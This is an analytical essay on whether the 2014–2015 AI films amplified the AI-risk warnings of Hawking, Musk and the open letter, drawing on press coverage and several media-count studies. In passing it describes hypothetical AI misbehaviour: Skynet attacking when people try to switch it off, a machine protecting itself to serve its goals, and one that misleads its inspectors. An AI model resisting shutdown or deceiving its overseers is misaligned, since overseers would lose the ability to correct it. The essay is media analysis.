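Some of these stories reversed cause and effect. Haynes wrote that the film inspired the essay, and TechRadar wrote of Hawking that it was "certain the movie got him thinking". But Wilczek had proposed an essay a month before the film opened, and Tegmark had brought Hawking in. In *Cosmic Quest*, an interview published shortly before June 2014, Naff described Tegmark as having rallied Hawking and others. Anyone relying on the press version, in which a famous physicist sees a film and becomes alarmed, would overrate the film's influence.

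The news stories also changed the danger that the essay described. TheBlaze reported that Hawking was warning about autonomous robots, although the essay never uses the word "robot". Tegmark later complained about a similar Daily Mail headline on the "rise of robots", and about the armed, evil-looking machines that illustrate such articles. TechRadar presented Siri as the danger. If *Transcendence* had distorted the coverage, we would expect these headlines to mention uploaded minds. None of them do, and robots were a stock image long before 2014.

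### What the comparison can show

Writers disagreed about how much attention the essay received. James Hamblin of The Atlantic said that the first version had drawn little. In *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, for the bioethics newsletter BioEdge, Symons thought the essay had received only modest attention even after two major outlets ran it, and quoted Hamblin's explanation that people already have "a hundred thousand things" to worry about. Mysterious Universe's *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Humanity's Worst Mistake?* (2014) said instead that when Hawking wrote, "the international press listened". Tegmark wrote that publishing the essay in the Huffington Post set off a wave of coverage that lasted for the rest of the year.

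None of them counted anything. Hamblin's remark fits the coverage better than Tegmark's, since the news outlets that followed the essay worked from The Independent. Tegmark also had an interest in the matter, because he was describing the first project of an institute he had founded. Coverage over the rest of the year does not look like a single wave either. The Georgia newsletter credited Musk's October remarks with starting the flurry of articles, and in December The Conversation wrote that Hawking had "revived the debate" with his BBC interview, which suggests it had died down.

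The two printings show fairly clearly that the link to *Transcendence* was not enough on its own to attract news coverage. Both versions opened with the film, and the first appeared at the top of a widely read site's front page on the film's opening weekend in the United States, but little coverage followed. The second version, published on 1 May, drew more stories, several of them American. By then the link had probably become less newsworthy, at least for American outlets, because the film was already failing at the box office.

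The comparison cannot isolate the effect of Hawking's name, which was on both versions. The web address of the Huffington Post article, as HackerNoon reproduces it, places the article under Hawking's name, although Tegmark calls the blog account his own. The new headline added both Hawking's name and the film's title. The outlet also changed, from a blog platform to a national newspaper that agencies were used to quoting. The date changed too, and so did the other news competing for space.

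The follow-up stories are not independent of one another. Editors may have noticed the essay because UPI had already covered it, and if so, one reporter's choice led to several of the headlines. The list of these stories also can't replace a count, because stories with Hawking in the headline are easier to find years later than stories without him.

A cleaner test would need one outlet to run the essay under different headlines in the same week, with and without each name, but none did. The best evidence on Hawking's name is therefore the headlines the seven outlets chose to write themselves.

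Even sources close to the authors gave Hawking most of the credit. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced that he had issued the warning "citing work done by" the institute, and left out his three co-authors. The essay only lists the institute as one of four non-profits. Russell was the only co-author whose field was AI, and Wilczek had proposed the essay, but newspapers wanted Hawking's name.

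Later writers quoted the essay without mentioning *Transcendence*, which was no longer news and hard to fit into a short quotation. TED took the lines about the biggest event in human history, which might also be the last, and credited them to Hawking alone, citing The Independent. The Goodreads description of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* quotes the same lines as Russell's, from an editorial he wrote with Hawking. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reports a 2016 speech in which Hawking returned to the contrast between the best and worst thing to happen to humanity. His endorsement of *Life 3.0*, as Penguin Random House prints it, repeats the essay's closing sentence almost word for word, including the phrase "scientists, industrialists and generals", which The Independent had cut.

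## How the warnings and the news stories used films

The Hawking essay was the only warning that opened with a film. Musk warned about AI four times between June and October 2014, Hawking repeated his warning in December, and the open letter followed in January. Each of these had a different prompt, none of them a film release. Films still came up in most of them, once because the speaker mentioned one and otherwise because a questioner or a reporter did.

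### Musk from June to October

CNBC interviewed Musk on 17 June 2014, just after ranking SpaceX first on its yearly list of disruptive companies. Julia Boorstin remarked that he hardly ever invested outside his own firms and asked about his investment in Vicarious, an AI company. According to the partial transcript in Glenn Beck's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014), Musk answered that he was not really after a return but liked to keep an eye on AI because it could have a dangerous outcome. When Kelly Evans, another interviewer, asked how, Musk said, "I mean, there have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator."

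Musk brought up *The Terminator* himself instead of giving an explanation. Evans asked which dangers anyone could do something about, and Musk said he didn't know. When Boorstin returned to the film, Musk explained that the people who built its AI had not expected it to turn out as it did. He compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. Fortune (2017) quotes him adding that there were "some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good.

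Musk cited *The Terminator* (1984), even though he had a cameo in *Transcendence*, which had opened two months earlier. He probably wanted a title that everybody knew.

Musk's choice of film annoyed some people who already took the subject seriously. In *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one reader took it as a sign that Musk imagined machines rebelling because they are evil. Another said it is often easier to introduce people to an idea through something familiar, even if it is inaccurate. A third said they had once thought anyone who feared AI was a "loony", because the reasons given all seemed easy to refute. The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that does enormous harm because its only goal is to make paperclips, had changed their mind. This is one anecdote from one forum, but it suggests how a famous film could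 reduce support for the warnings. Other readers defended the film by quoting its dialogue. Skynet, its military AI, attacks when people try to switch it off, which is fairly close to the serious argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself.

Beck, a conservative radio host, read Musk's answer on air the next morning. He told listeners that Musk thought a "Terminator-like scenario" was feasible, and recast Musk's reason for investing as keeping an eye on "killer robots". He sided with Musk and complained that the interviewers had brushed Musk off.

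The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* quotes Musk's August tweet recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that "we need to be super careful with AI". He also recommended another book, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, about how AI might end the human era.

Musk was most specific in early October, when he spoke with the writer Walter Isaacson at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. According to Geier's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014), he worried about a machine that keeps improving itself and has a harmful "utility function", the measure of success that it tries to maximise. His example was a spam-deleting program that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people, since they send it. The program needs no malice, consciousness or robot body to do this. But Geier began with HAL 9000, Skynet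 and the machines of *The Matrix*, and described the usual plot as machines that "become sentient and decide to wipe out humanity", so readers met a quite different kind of machine before the spam filter. If films distorted the warning here, films from 1968, 1984 and 1999 were enough to do it, before any of the three 2015 films had opened.

The most widely repeated remark came from Musk on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. An audience member asked whether he planned to go into AI and whether it was close to being ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to want national and perhaps international oversight. He then compared AI to a story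 in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons, but fails.

The questioner then asked whether this meant there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, referring to the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL would be easy, "like a puppy dog" compared with a real AI, implying that the film had understated the danger.

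Headline writers preferred Musk's comparison of AI to a demon. Kedmey (2014) used it in the Time story *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, which Fortune reprinted. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER, goes straight from the demon to Musk's investments and his tweet. The Daily Dot added Skynet in a joke about Halloween, which was a week after the symposium. It also said that Hawking's essay had "made waves this spring", but did not mention the film in the essay's first sentence.

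### The BBC interview and the open letter

Hawking gave his best-known warning in an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. He was presenting a new communication system from Intel, which used word prediction from the British company SwiftKey. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* describes the warning as his answer to a question about this system. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a rebuttal by an AI expert, says the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI. Both can be right if the interviewer naturally moved on from the software on Hawking's computer to AI in general.

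Hawking began by saying that the primitive forms of AI that already existed had proved very useful. But full AI, he said, could "spell the end of the human race", because it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. This is Good's intelligence explosion, as in the essay seven months earlier, but this time neither Hawking nor the BBC's reporter named a film.

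The news agency AFP compared Hawking's prediction to the *Terminator* films within a day of his warning. The website Space Daily carried the report as *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). Newspapers and websites around the world reprint AFP's copy, so one writer's comparison could reach many readers who would take it for part of the warning.

The open letter had the least to do with films. It names none and predicts no catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute wrote it for researchers, and it came out of the conference in Puerto Rico. It lists progress in fields such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, describes the potential benefits as huge, and calls for more research so that AI systems do what people want.

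| Warning | What prompted it | Film the speaker brought up | Film someone else added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk on CNBC, 17 June 2014 | A question about an investment | *The Terminator* | |
| Musk's tweet, August 2014 | Bostrom's book | None | |
| Musk in San Francisco, October 2014 | A conversation on stage | None reported | *2001*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* |
| Musk at MIT, 24 October 2014 | A question from the audience | None | *2001*, *The Terminator* |
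| Hawking on the BBC, 2 December 2014 | His new communication system | None | *The Terminator* |
| The open letter, 12 January 2015 | A scientific conference | None | |

None of the four films appears in the table, although *Transcendence* was out before all six warnings. The older films may have influenced the speakers. Musk told Isaacson that he may spend too much time on science fiction. But that influence would have come from decades of stories about machines, and the films released in 2014 and 2015 could have added little to it.

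### Fourteen news stories

Fourteen stories published between December 2014 and June 2015 show how journalists combined the warnings with films. The set excludes reviews and plain interviews with film-makers. Four stories start from a warning, five start from one film, and five are trend pieces about the run of AI films. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each kind was.

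Three of the four that start from a warning date from the days after Hawking's BBC interview. AFP and Audioboom both used *The Terminator*. IBTimes UK went further and turned the warning into a list of films. Its writer predicted that people would ignore Hawking, as they ignore other clever people, but would drop everything to watch a good film, and offered seven entries:

- the *Terminator* series
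- *Avengers: Age of Ultron*
- the *Matrix* trilogy
- *Tron: Legacy*
- the *Alien* series with *Prometheus*
- *Blade Runner*
- *2001: A Space Odyssey*

Only one of the four films is on the list, and it would not be released for almost five months. The writer left out *Transcendence*, which was already out and comes closest to the runaway machine that Hawking described, and *Ex Machina*, which was seven weeks from opening in Britain. Several of the entries have little to do with Hawking's argument. The villain of *Tron: Legacy* wants to invade the human world after a quarrel over who deserved credit for some video games, and the androids in *Blade Runner* want their freedom. The writer was evidently willing to include any film with an artificial person in it. As the shared hook answer predicts, the writer published the list because of Hawking and used the films to fill the page.

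The American radio programme Science Friday is harder to classify. On 10 April 2015, the day *Ex Machina* opened in the United States, it broadcast *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 28-minute panel that included Russell. Its web page leads with the fears of Musk, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and lists a review of *Ex Machina* among the extras. The warnings could explain the topic but not the date, since they would have been reason enough for the programme in February too. The show had also used a film as a news hook before, when it invited Russell on to discuss *Transcendence* eleven months earlier. Its producers may well have chosen the date to coincide with the release of *Ex Machina*.

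The five stories that start from a film are the most useful for the amplification question, because all five repeat warnings that were months old. Zehr's (2015) article in Discover magazine, *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on the day the film opened in America. Zehr described Ultron's powers from a Marvel handbook and called the theme timely because of "some high-profile AI concerns lately". He then quoted Musk at MIT, reported Musk's $10 million gift, quoted Gates from an online question session in January, and cited Hawking on the "worst mistake in history", from the essay that The Independent had run exactly a year earlier. The film gave Zehr an occasion to repeat these remarks to readers who may have come for the superhero. But he found the film worth a science article partly because Musk and Hawking had spoken, so the influence ran in both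 directions.

*Chappie* had the same effect two months earlier. NBC News' *'Chappie' Doesn't Think Robots Will Destroy the World* starts with Hawking's words to the BBC and later cites Musk's tweet and gift. It explains the paperclip thought experiment and how a machine that modifies itself could become steadily smarter, and so covers more of the argument than AFP's report on Hawking. It gives at least as much room to people who doubted the danger as to those who warned of it. The doubters include the film's director and the roboticist Alan Winfield, who thought people were too pessimistic.

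The Conversation's *Chappie suggests it's time to think about the rights of robots* also quotes Hawking, Gates and Musk, but is mainly about how people ought to treat a thinking machine. The Conversation's *Ex Machina is less a movie about the nature of AI* treats the machine that outgrows its makers as a film cliché, and expresses regret that the same three men had given the fear more credence. These writers repeated the warnings because of a film, but some did so to disagree with them.

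Seth Fletcher, an editor at Scientific American, went to see *Chappie* for insight into whether to embrace AI or fear it. In *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*, he concluded that the film offered little. He wrote that the real debate was between Musk, Hawking and Bostrom on one side and AI researchers who thought the fears misplaced on the other. A paper that DeepMind had published in Nature the week before persuaded him that the subject was not "paranoid, frivolous, or fantastical". It described a program that had taught itself to play 49 Atari games, about half of them as well as a person could. Zehr discussed the same paper. It gave science journalists a reason to write about AI in the spring of 2015 that was unrelated to the films or the warnings. Because it appeared just before *Chappie* opened, a rise in coverage that March might be due to the paper.

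The trend pieces about AI films mostly leave out the warnings. TheWrap's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron,' 'Ex Machina' Reflect Hollywood's Growing Obsession With Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins with *Avengers*' huge opening weekend in America, then discusses *Ex Machina*, *Chappie*, *Her*, the television series *Humans* and a planned new *Blade Runner*. It attributes these productions to the devices in people's pockets and homes. Mark Digby, the production designer of *Ex Machina*, credits voice recognition, and an editor at Wired describes a wristband that may one day communicate with a thermostat. Only one sentence mentions the warnings, reporting that unnamed "technology executives and scholars" had attracted attention by calling for human supervision of AI. Carlos Guestrin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, then suggests leaving the drama on the screen.

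Three other articles name neither Hawking nor Musk. The think tank IEET traced the fear of machines to *Metropolis* (1927) and tied it to computer viruses and data breaches. Den of Geek asked whether we can trust the companies that make our gadgets. It noted that Google had won a patent in April 2015 for allotting tasks among robots, which led journalists to ask if the company was building a robot army. The Hindu drew lessons about hubris and about how poorly ambiguous human language suits machines.

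Only SiliconANGLE's *The 3 most terrifying A.I. films of the last 3 years* (2015) mentioned Hawking, in a joke that he might have picked up his views from *The Terminator*. Its three choices are *Ex Machina*, *Her* and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* about a woman who buys a copy of her dead partner. The writer concluded that fear of AI had shifted from the end of the world to interference with love.

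Articles about several AI films were less likely to mention Hawking or Musk than articles about a single film. All five single-film stories name both men. The difference may be due to who wrote them. Science writers and academics wrote most of the single-film stories, while entertainment and culture writers wrote most of the trend pieces and explained the run of films by the audience's own gadgets, especially phones. If the difference held in a larger set of articles, it would count against the idea that the films together created a mood in which the warnings flourished.

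News stories also began linking films to the warnings well before the films opened. In 2014 Business Insider reported the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that Hollywood makes people dislike technology, remarked that Thiel would not enjoy the next *Avengers* film, and went on to Hawking's and Musk's warnings from earlier that year. Its reporter expected the film to have "a bit more resonance" because AI was coming to phones and homes. Counting only stories published after opening day would miss such coverage.

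### The warnings as advertising

A24 also drew on the warnings to promote *Ex Machina*, which it released in a few US cinemas on 10 April 2015 and widely on 24 April. Its Tinder campaign in March had relied on Ava's charm, but in the week before the wide release it put out a trailer built around quotations from real people. TweakTown's *Final 'Ex Machina' trailer filled with tech giants AI concerns* lists Gates, Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page and Hawking, and Daily Dead also reported quotations from Gates and Hawking. /Film's *Great New 'Ex Machina' Trailer Warns Of The Arrival Of Artificial Intelligence* argued that A24 had cut the trailer for a wide audience, since it gives away how Nathan made Ava.

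The trailer ends with a line from Gates, which CinemaBlend's *Chilling New Ex Machina Trailer Warns Of The Dangers Of A.I* gives as "I don't understand why some people are not concerned." In Zehr's quotation of the original, Gates first agreed with "Elon Musk and some others." The trailer omits that agreement, which makes his comment on a debate sound like a final judgment.

This is firm evidence of reverse influence for one film in one country. A24 expected the warnings to sell tickets, though the trailer can't show whether they did. The trailer also spread the warnings a little further, since everyone who watched it read Hawking's and Gates's worries, including people who never looked at a science page. A count of newspaper articles would miss those viewers.

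At least one reporter thought Hawking's warning came before the film. Seifert wrote in *There's A Brand New Trailer For Ex Machina* that the film "spins out of" Hawking's statement about the end of the human race. Hawking made that statement in December 2014, more than a year after Garland had finished his main shoot.

A24 marketed *Ex Machina* with a fear that Garland only partly shared. Interviewers kept asking him about Hawking and Musk, and he agreed with them more than his sympathy for Ava would suggest. He told Hypable that their claim that AI could be dangerous seemed "potentially true and potentially reasonable", and added that the same went for nuclear power. In Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (2015), he said there were plenty of legitimate reasons to fear superintelligence, such as machines in charge of drones that decide whom to kill.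 When Popular Science asked whether he shared the two men's fear, in *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, he said he was cautiously optimistic. He argued that if strong AI is possible, someone will build it, so the useful question is how to handle it. He thought alarm might be correct, as long as it did not stop the work. He told Motherboard that he was "much more distrustful of people than I am of AIs".

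Garland's case rests on the comparison with nuclear weapons, which humanity has so far survived thanks to what he called checks and balances. The comparison leaves out the part of the argument that worried Hawking, that a machine could redesign itself and try to mislead its inspectors. A bomb does neither, so surviving nuclear weapons is little evidence for Garland's assumption that checks would hold against such a machine.

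He also told Engadget that a film like his might not help public understanding, because it encourages people to expect machines that resemble us, and real ones probably won't. He was wary of the press for a similar reason. In 2014 many outlets reported that a program had passed the Turing test, a claim he called "completely ridiculous".

Sony's campaign for *Chappie* drew on the AI debate but, as far as the record shows, did not name Hawking or Musk. Fletcher reported that its publicists were offering interviews with a roboticist from the California Institute of Technology, who had not worked on the film. Reporters were the ones who brought up Hawking and Musk. Popular Mechanics' *Neill Blomkamp*, for instance, contrasts their alarm with the director's optimism before the interview begins. At the New York press conference, which Collider transcribed, Sharlto Copley, who plays the robot, said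 of owning one, "I would just like mine not to kill me," and Hugh Jackman recalled that people had expected the railway to end civilisation too.

Blomkamp told NBC News that the fear of AI was "an emotional gut reaction" and that he expected a machine a thousand times as intelligent as us to do immeasurable good. While making the film, he had also come to doubt that people could build such a machine at all. In an interview with Taylor (2015), *Neill Blomkamp's futurist fixation*, he said that a real strong AI would be nothing like Chappie. It would be information on a server that copied itself to every computer it could reach, and if it wanted a body it would pick an efficient one that looked nothing like a person. This is much closer to what Hawking and his co-authors had in mind than anything in *Chappie*, but Blomkamp left it out of the film because he wanted to tell a story about an innocent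 in a brutal place.

Taylor also asked whether he hoped his films would change how people think. "People don't come out of theatres and join political movements," Blomkamp answered. He conceded that hundreds of films on one topic might slowly "push the needle", though nobody could measure the effect of any single one. Film-makers on a publicity tour seldom play down their own importance this way, and his guess fits the way reporters still referred to *The Terminator* thirty years later. It also suggests that four films in thirteen months were too few to matter much.

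The evidence on *Avengers* is weaker. In *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' stars discuss the positive effects, drawbacks of technology*, the Associated Press interviewed the cast, and one of them said it was "not an accident" that Musk and Hawking were speaking out against AI as it appeared on screen. The timing suggests it was, since Whedon had outlined the film in December 2012, before the warnings. Three weeks after Hawking's BBC interview, Entertainment Weekly published a feature on the coming year's AI films. DCMarvelFreshman (2014) relayed it to fans in *Joss Whedon Comments On Artificial Intelligence Aspect Of AVENGERS*, giving its subject as whether the AI we create will destroy us all. Whedon replied with a story about parents and children, in which we make something in our own image and it asks, "Well, why was I made? I want to kill Daddy." He was proudest of Ultron's instability, describing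 a robot with 3,000 years of recorded history in its head and the temper of a "pouty teen". He gave no view on Hawking or Musk in these remarks.

### A film about Hawking himself

*The Theory of Everything* is also relevant to the coverage in December 2014, although it has no AI in it. The film stars Eddie Redmayne as Hawking and tells the story of his first marriage and his illness. It opened in American cinemas on 7 November 2014, three and a half weeks before the BBC interview, and in British ones on 1 January 2015. When Hawking made his prediction, editors therefore had a film about him that was already showing in America and would soon open in Britain. Hawking let the film-makers use his synthesised voice, which he also discussed with the BBC.

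The early coverage did not connect Hawking's interview with The Theory of Everything, the film about him, though the two had so much in common that reporters could easily have done so. The BBC explained that Hawking kept the robotic voice because it had become his "trademark", but did not mention that audiences could hear it in the film. Neither did AFP, which reported the same remark. IBTimes UK listed seven films in response to Hawking but did not include the one about him. The interview took place because of Intel's new system, and nothing suggests that anyone arranged it to promote the film.

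A film that was already attracting talk of awards may have made Hawking more famous that winter, and editors might have given his views on AI more space as a result, even in stories that never mention the film. A fair test would compare how prominently newspapers covered his remarks on other subjects before and after November, such as the warning about terrorists and the internet that he gave in the same interview. The coverage of the essay in May 2014 is some evidence that he did not need the film to get attention, because all seven outlets put him in the headline six months before it opened. But if counts of AI coverage peak in December 2014, the film may have contributed by making people more interested in Hawking.

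## What counts of news coverage show

The fourteen stories show how journalists connected the films to the warnings, but not how much coverage AI received or when it grew. Several research teams have counted news stories over periods that include 2014 and 2015. None of them tried to measure how films affect news coverage, so their counts are only indirect evidence about the four films.

Film reviews complicate all of these counts. Reviews of *Ex Machina* nearly always contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase returns more results when the film opens, even if editors run no extra stories about the technology. Amplification also requires an increase in stories about the danger.

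### Thirty years of one newspaper

The longest detailed count covers only The New York Times. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and found a little over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read each paragraph. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control.

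AI's share of the paper's articles began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before *Transcendence* opened. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he may have been inclined to think it important. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

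Worry about loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level as a share of AI articles. But the count includes only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few extra articles in one spring could change the figure for a whole year.

The definition of "loss of control" also causes trouble. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the category with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", and these were probably among the examples they gave the workers. The articles run to May 2016, so the workers labelled them after *Ex Machina* was released. A worker who read a paragraph from a review of the film therefore had good reason to tick "loss of control".

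A paragraph counted as expressing a concern if it received at least one vote out of three. Fast and Horvitz chose this rule after testing it on another concern, military uses of AI. Requiring two votes removed every false label but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Requiring one vote caught all of them, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The one-vote rule is sensible for a rare topic, but it makes discussion of films more likely to be counted as concern. Some of the rise around 2015 may come from articles about *Ex Machina* itself, which would be weak evidence that the film made journalists worry.

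Fast and Horvitz then checked whether the trend went beyond one newspaper. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence. The program was right about 80% of the time in a check of 100 posts. Concern about loss of control rose on Reddit in much the same way, so the trend was not peculiar to New York editors. But the program had learned from the same labels, and Reddit users talk about films a great deal, so its results may have the same problem.

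The paper's two measures of fiction in AI coverage show different trends. Fast and Horvitz measured how strongly each of the newspaper's subject keywords was associated with articles about AI. The association with "science fiction" peaked in the early 1990s. Their sample of typical keywords for 2010 to 2015 includes "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "doomsday", but nothing to do with cinema. ("Doomsday" could qualify with only two AI articles, and its inclusion may be due to the Doomsday Clock.) But the workers' labels show that AI in fiction became a more common theme over the thirty years. Both can be true if the newspaper wrote more about fictional machines while its coverage of real ones grew faster.

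### Killer robots and the peak of 2015

For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched a much larger collection of 7.9 million articles, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The team searched for words characteristic of four frames and found at least one frame in 3,207 of the AI articles, or 2.6%.

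| Frame | What it describes | Articles, 2012–2020 | Year its share of AI articles peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 2015 |
| World Without Work | Machines replacing workers | 688 | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 2015 |

The Killer Robots frame was almost as common as Competition in 2015, when three of the four films came out, two of them featuring armed robots. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. At first sight, this pattern appears to support amplification.

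An article counted toward the frame if it mentioned AI and at least one term from a list. Most of the terms concern weapons, such as "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war", but the list also includes "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control". A report on Hawking's interview that did not mention weapons could count as a killer-robot story if the reporter called AI a threat to humanity, but a report that quoted only Hawking's words about the end of the human race might not count. The peak therefore combines coverage of the campaign against autonomous weapons with an unknown share of the coverage of the warnings.

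To explain the peak, Imbrie and colleagues noted that it coincided with a great deal of activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban on such weapons. The only evidence for this link is that both happened in the same year, which is also the only evidence for the films. The researchers did suggest that a smaller rise in 2017 might be due to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed at a United Nations meeting and that spread widely online. However, "slaughterbots" is one of the search terms, so any article that named the film alongside AI counted automatically. They did not mention any of the four films in connection with 2015.

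Even if the films increased the number of killer-robot stories, they do not obviously explain why articles about lost jobs and arms races also peaked in 2015. *Ex Machina* and *Avengers* are not about unemployment or a technological race between nations, and *Chappie* touches on jobs only through its robot police. A single cause behind all three peaks would make more sense, such as the rapid progress in AI and companies' spending on it, which gave people several things to argue about at once. That would favour the shared hook answer.

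The weapons letter, which came after the films, may also help explain the counts. It warned of a "military AI arms race" and asked for a ban, so an article quoting it could match the search terms for both Competition and Killer Robots. Imbrie and colleagues counted such an article once under each frame, but reported few overlaps.

The 2015 peaks may also be partly due to later growth in AI coverage, because they are peaks in a share of AI articles, and a share can fall when the total grows. Competition made up 1.3% of AI articles in 2020, with 728 occurrences, which implies that around 56,000 of the 125,567 articles date from that year. Many of the articles were company announcements, and three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the whole collection. Companies seldom announce that their product will destroy jobs or threaten humanity, so as their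 releases multiplied, the share of every gloomy frame would have fallen at about the same time. Economic Gold Rush, a frame companies like to use, peaked three years later.

The word searches also missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six that the search should have caught, which they considered a low number. At that rate, though, the search would have missed about 3,000 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as it found. The New York Times alone accounts for a quarter of the Killer Robots articles, and the collection leaves out The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, so the habits of a few editors could have shifted the result.

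They left "terminator" out of their search terms because it produced too many false matches. They counted it afterwards and reported in their notes that it appeared in 71 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, about one in seven. Articles with this frame named Musk more often than anyone else.

### The articles of 2014, month by month

Only one study lists its articles with dates: *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2015), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta. Jones collected all 340 articles from 2014 that contained the words "artificial intelligence" on the websites of four newspapers: 130 from The New York Times, 114 from The Sydney Morning Herald, 68 from The Guardian and 28 from the Toronto Star. After setting aside duplicates, passing mentions and thin pieces, Jones analysed the 105 that argued at length about the good or harm AI might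 do.

He sorted what he read into three frames. The most common was competition, which covered autonomous weapons, job losses, and rivalry with China or with companies such as Google. The second, nature, was about whether machines can or should replace people as companions, carers or drivers. The third, artifice, presented AI through fiction, magic and religious faith.

Jones thought it difficult to find any article that did not mention a film, and he wrote that threatening headlines almost always led to a mention of *The Terminator*. He listed *Transcendence* among the films that came up, but gave it no special role. He did not count these mentions, and the figure of one in seven from Imbrie and colleagues is far lower than "almost always". The difference may arise because Jones read long pieces, many of them by columnists, while Imbrie and colleagues also searched newswires and trade publications.

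*Her* had a different effect, bringing its own theme into the news. Jones found that many articles published after the film's release in December 2013 were about whether people might fall in love with their technology. Of the 16 articles from January and February 2014 that he chose for close reading, four have headlines about love or sex with machines, and one of these names the film.

Jones recommended comparing the coverage with a timeline of the year's events but did not do so himself. His appendix makes a rough comparison possible because it lists the date and headline of all 316 articles that remain after removing duplicates. The monthly counts below come from that list and are not part of his analysis. "Chosen" articles are those he marked for close reading. The appendix marks 104, one fewer than the total he gives.

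| Month of 2014 | All articles | Chosen | Headlines naming one of the four films | Headlines naming Musk or Hawking in connection with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| February | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| March | 22 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| April | 28 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| May | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 38 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| July | 23 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| August | 30 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
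| October | 30 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| November | 22 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| December | 30 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

These numbers are small. If articles appeared at random at an average of 26 a month, about two months in three would have between 21 and 31, so April's 28 would not be unusual. Six of the April headlines name *Transcendence*, which accounts for the excess over the neighbouring months. Without them April has 22 articles, against 22 in March and 23 in May. The film seems to have added little coverage beyond its own reviews and features.

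Eleven headlines name one of the four films, eight of them *Transcendence*. The other three are about a trailer for *Chappie*, its prospects at the cinema, and footage of Ultron that Marvel showed at Comic-Con. Jones chose none of the eleven for close reading, meaning he found no long argument about AI's benefits or dangers in them. The closest candidate is a Sydney Morning Herald piece from 27 April on the science behind *Transcendence*. He chose five of the six headlines about Musk's or Hawking's warnings. He also chose two headlines that name *The Terminator*, one of them about Musk.

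April had only five chosen articles and May had four, the second-lowest figure of the year, while December had 15. This is roughly what we would expect if the warnings led to discussion of AI's dangers and the film did not. No headline from April or May mentions the Hawking essay, but it appeared in The Independent, which is not one of the four newspapers, and a rival paper had little reason to follow it up.

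June has the highest totals, but not because of a film or a warning. On 9 June newspapers reported that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, which Garland later called ridiculous. Fifteen of the month's 38 headlines are about this claim. Google's purchase of DeepMind accounts for seven of January's headlines, and *Her* accounts for three.

### Other counts that include the two years

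Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, found no support for the claim that news coverage of AI was negative. They used Google's software for scoring the tone of a text to analyze AI news from 1956 to 2018. They were testing what they called "Terminator Syndrome", the belief, common among engineers, that the press frightens people with pictures of the Terminator. Their result counts against the idea that films turned the press as a whole against AI. It is weaker evidence about a single burst of alarm, because an average over six decades can hide a few months of negative coverage. Tone is also a poor measure of fear, since a favorable review of a film about a murderous robot would probably score as positive.

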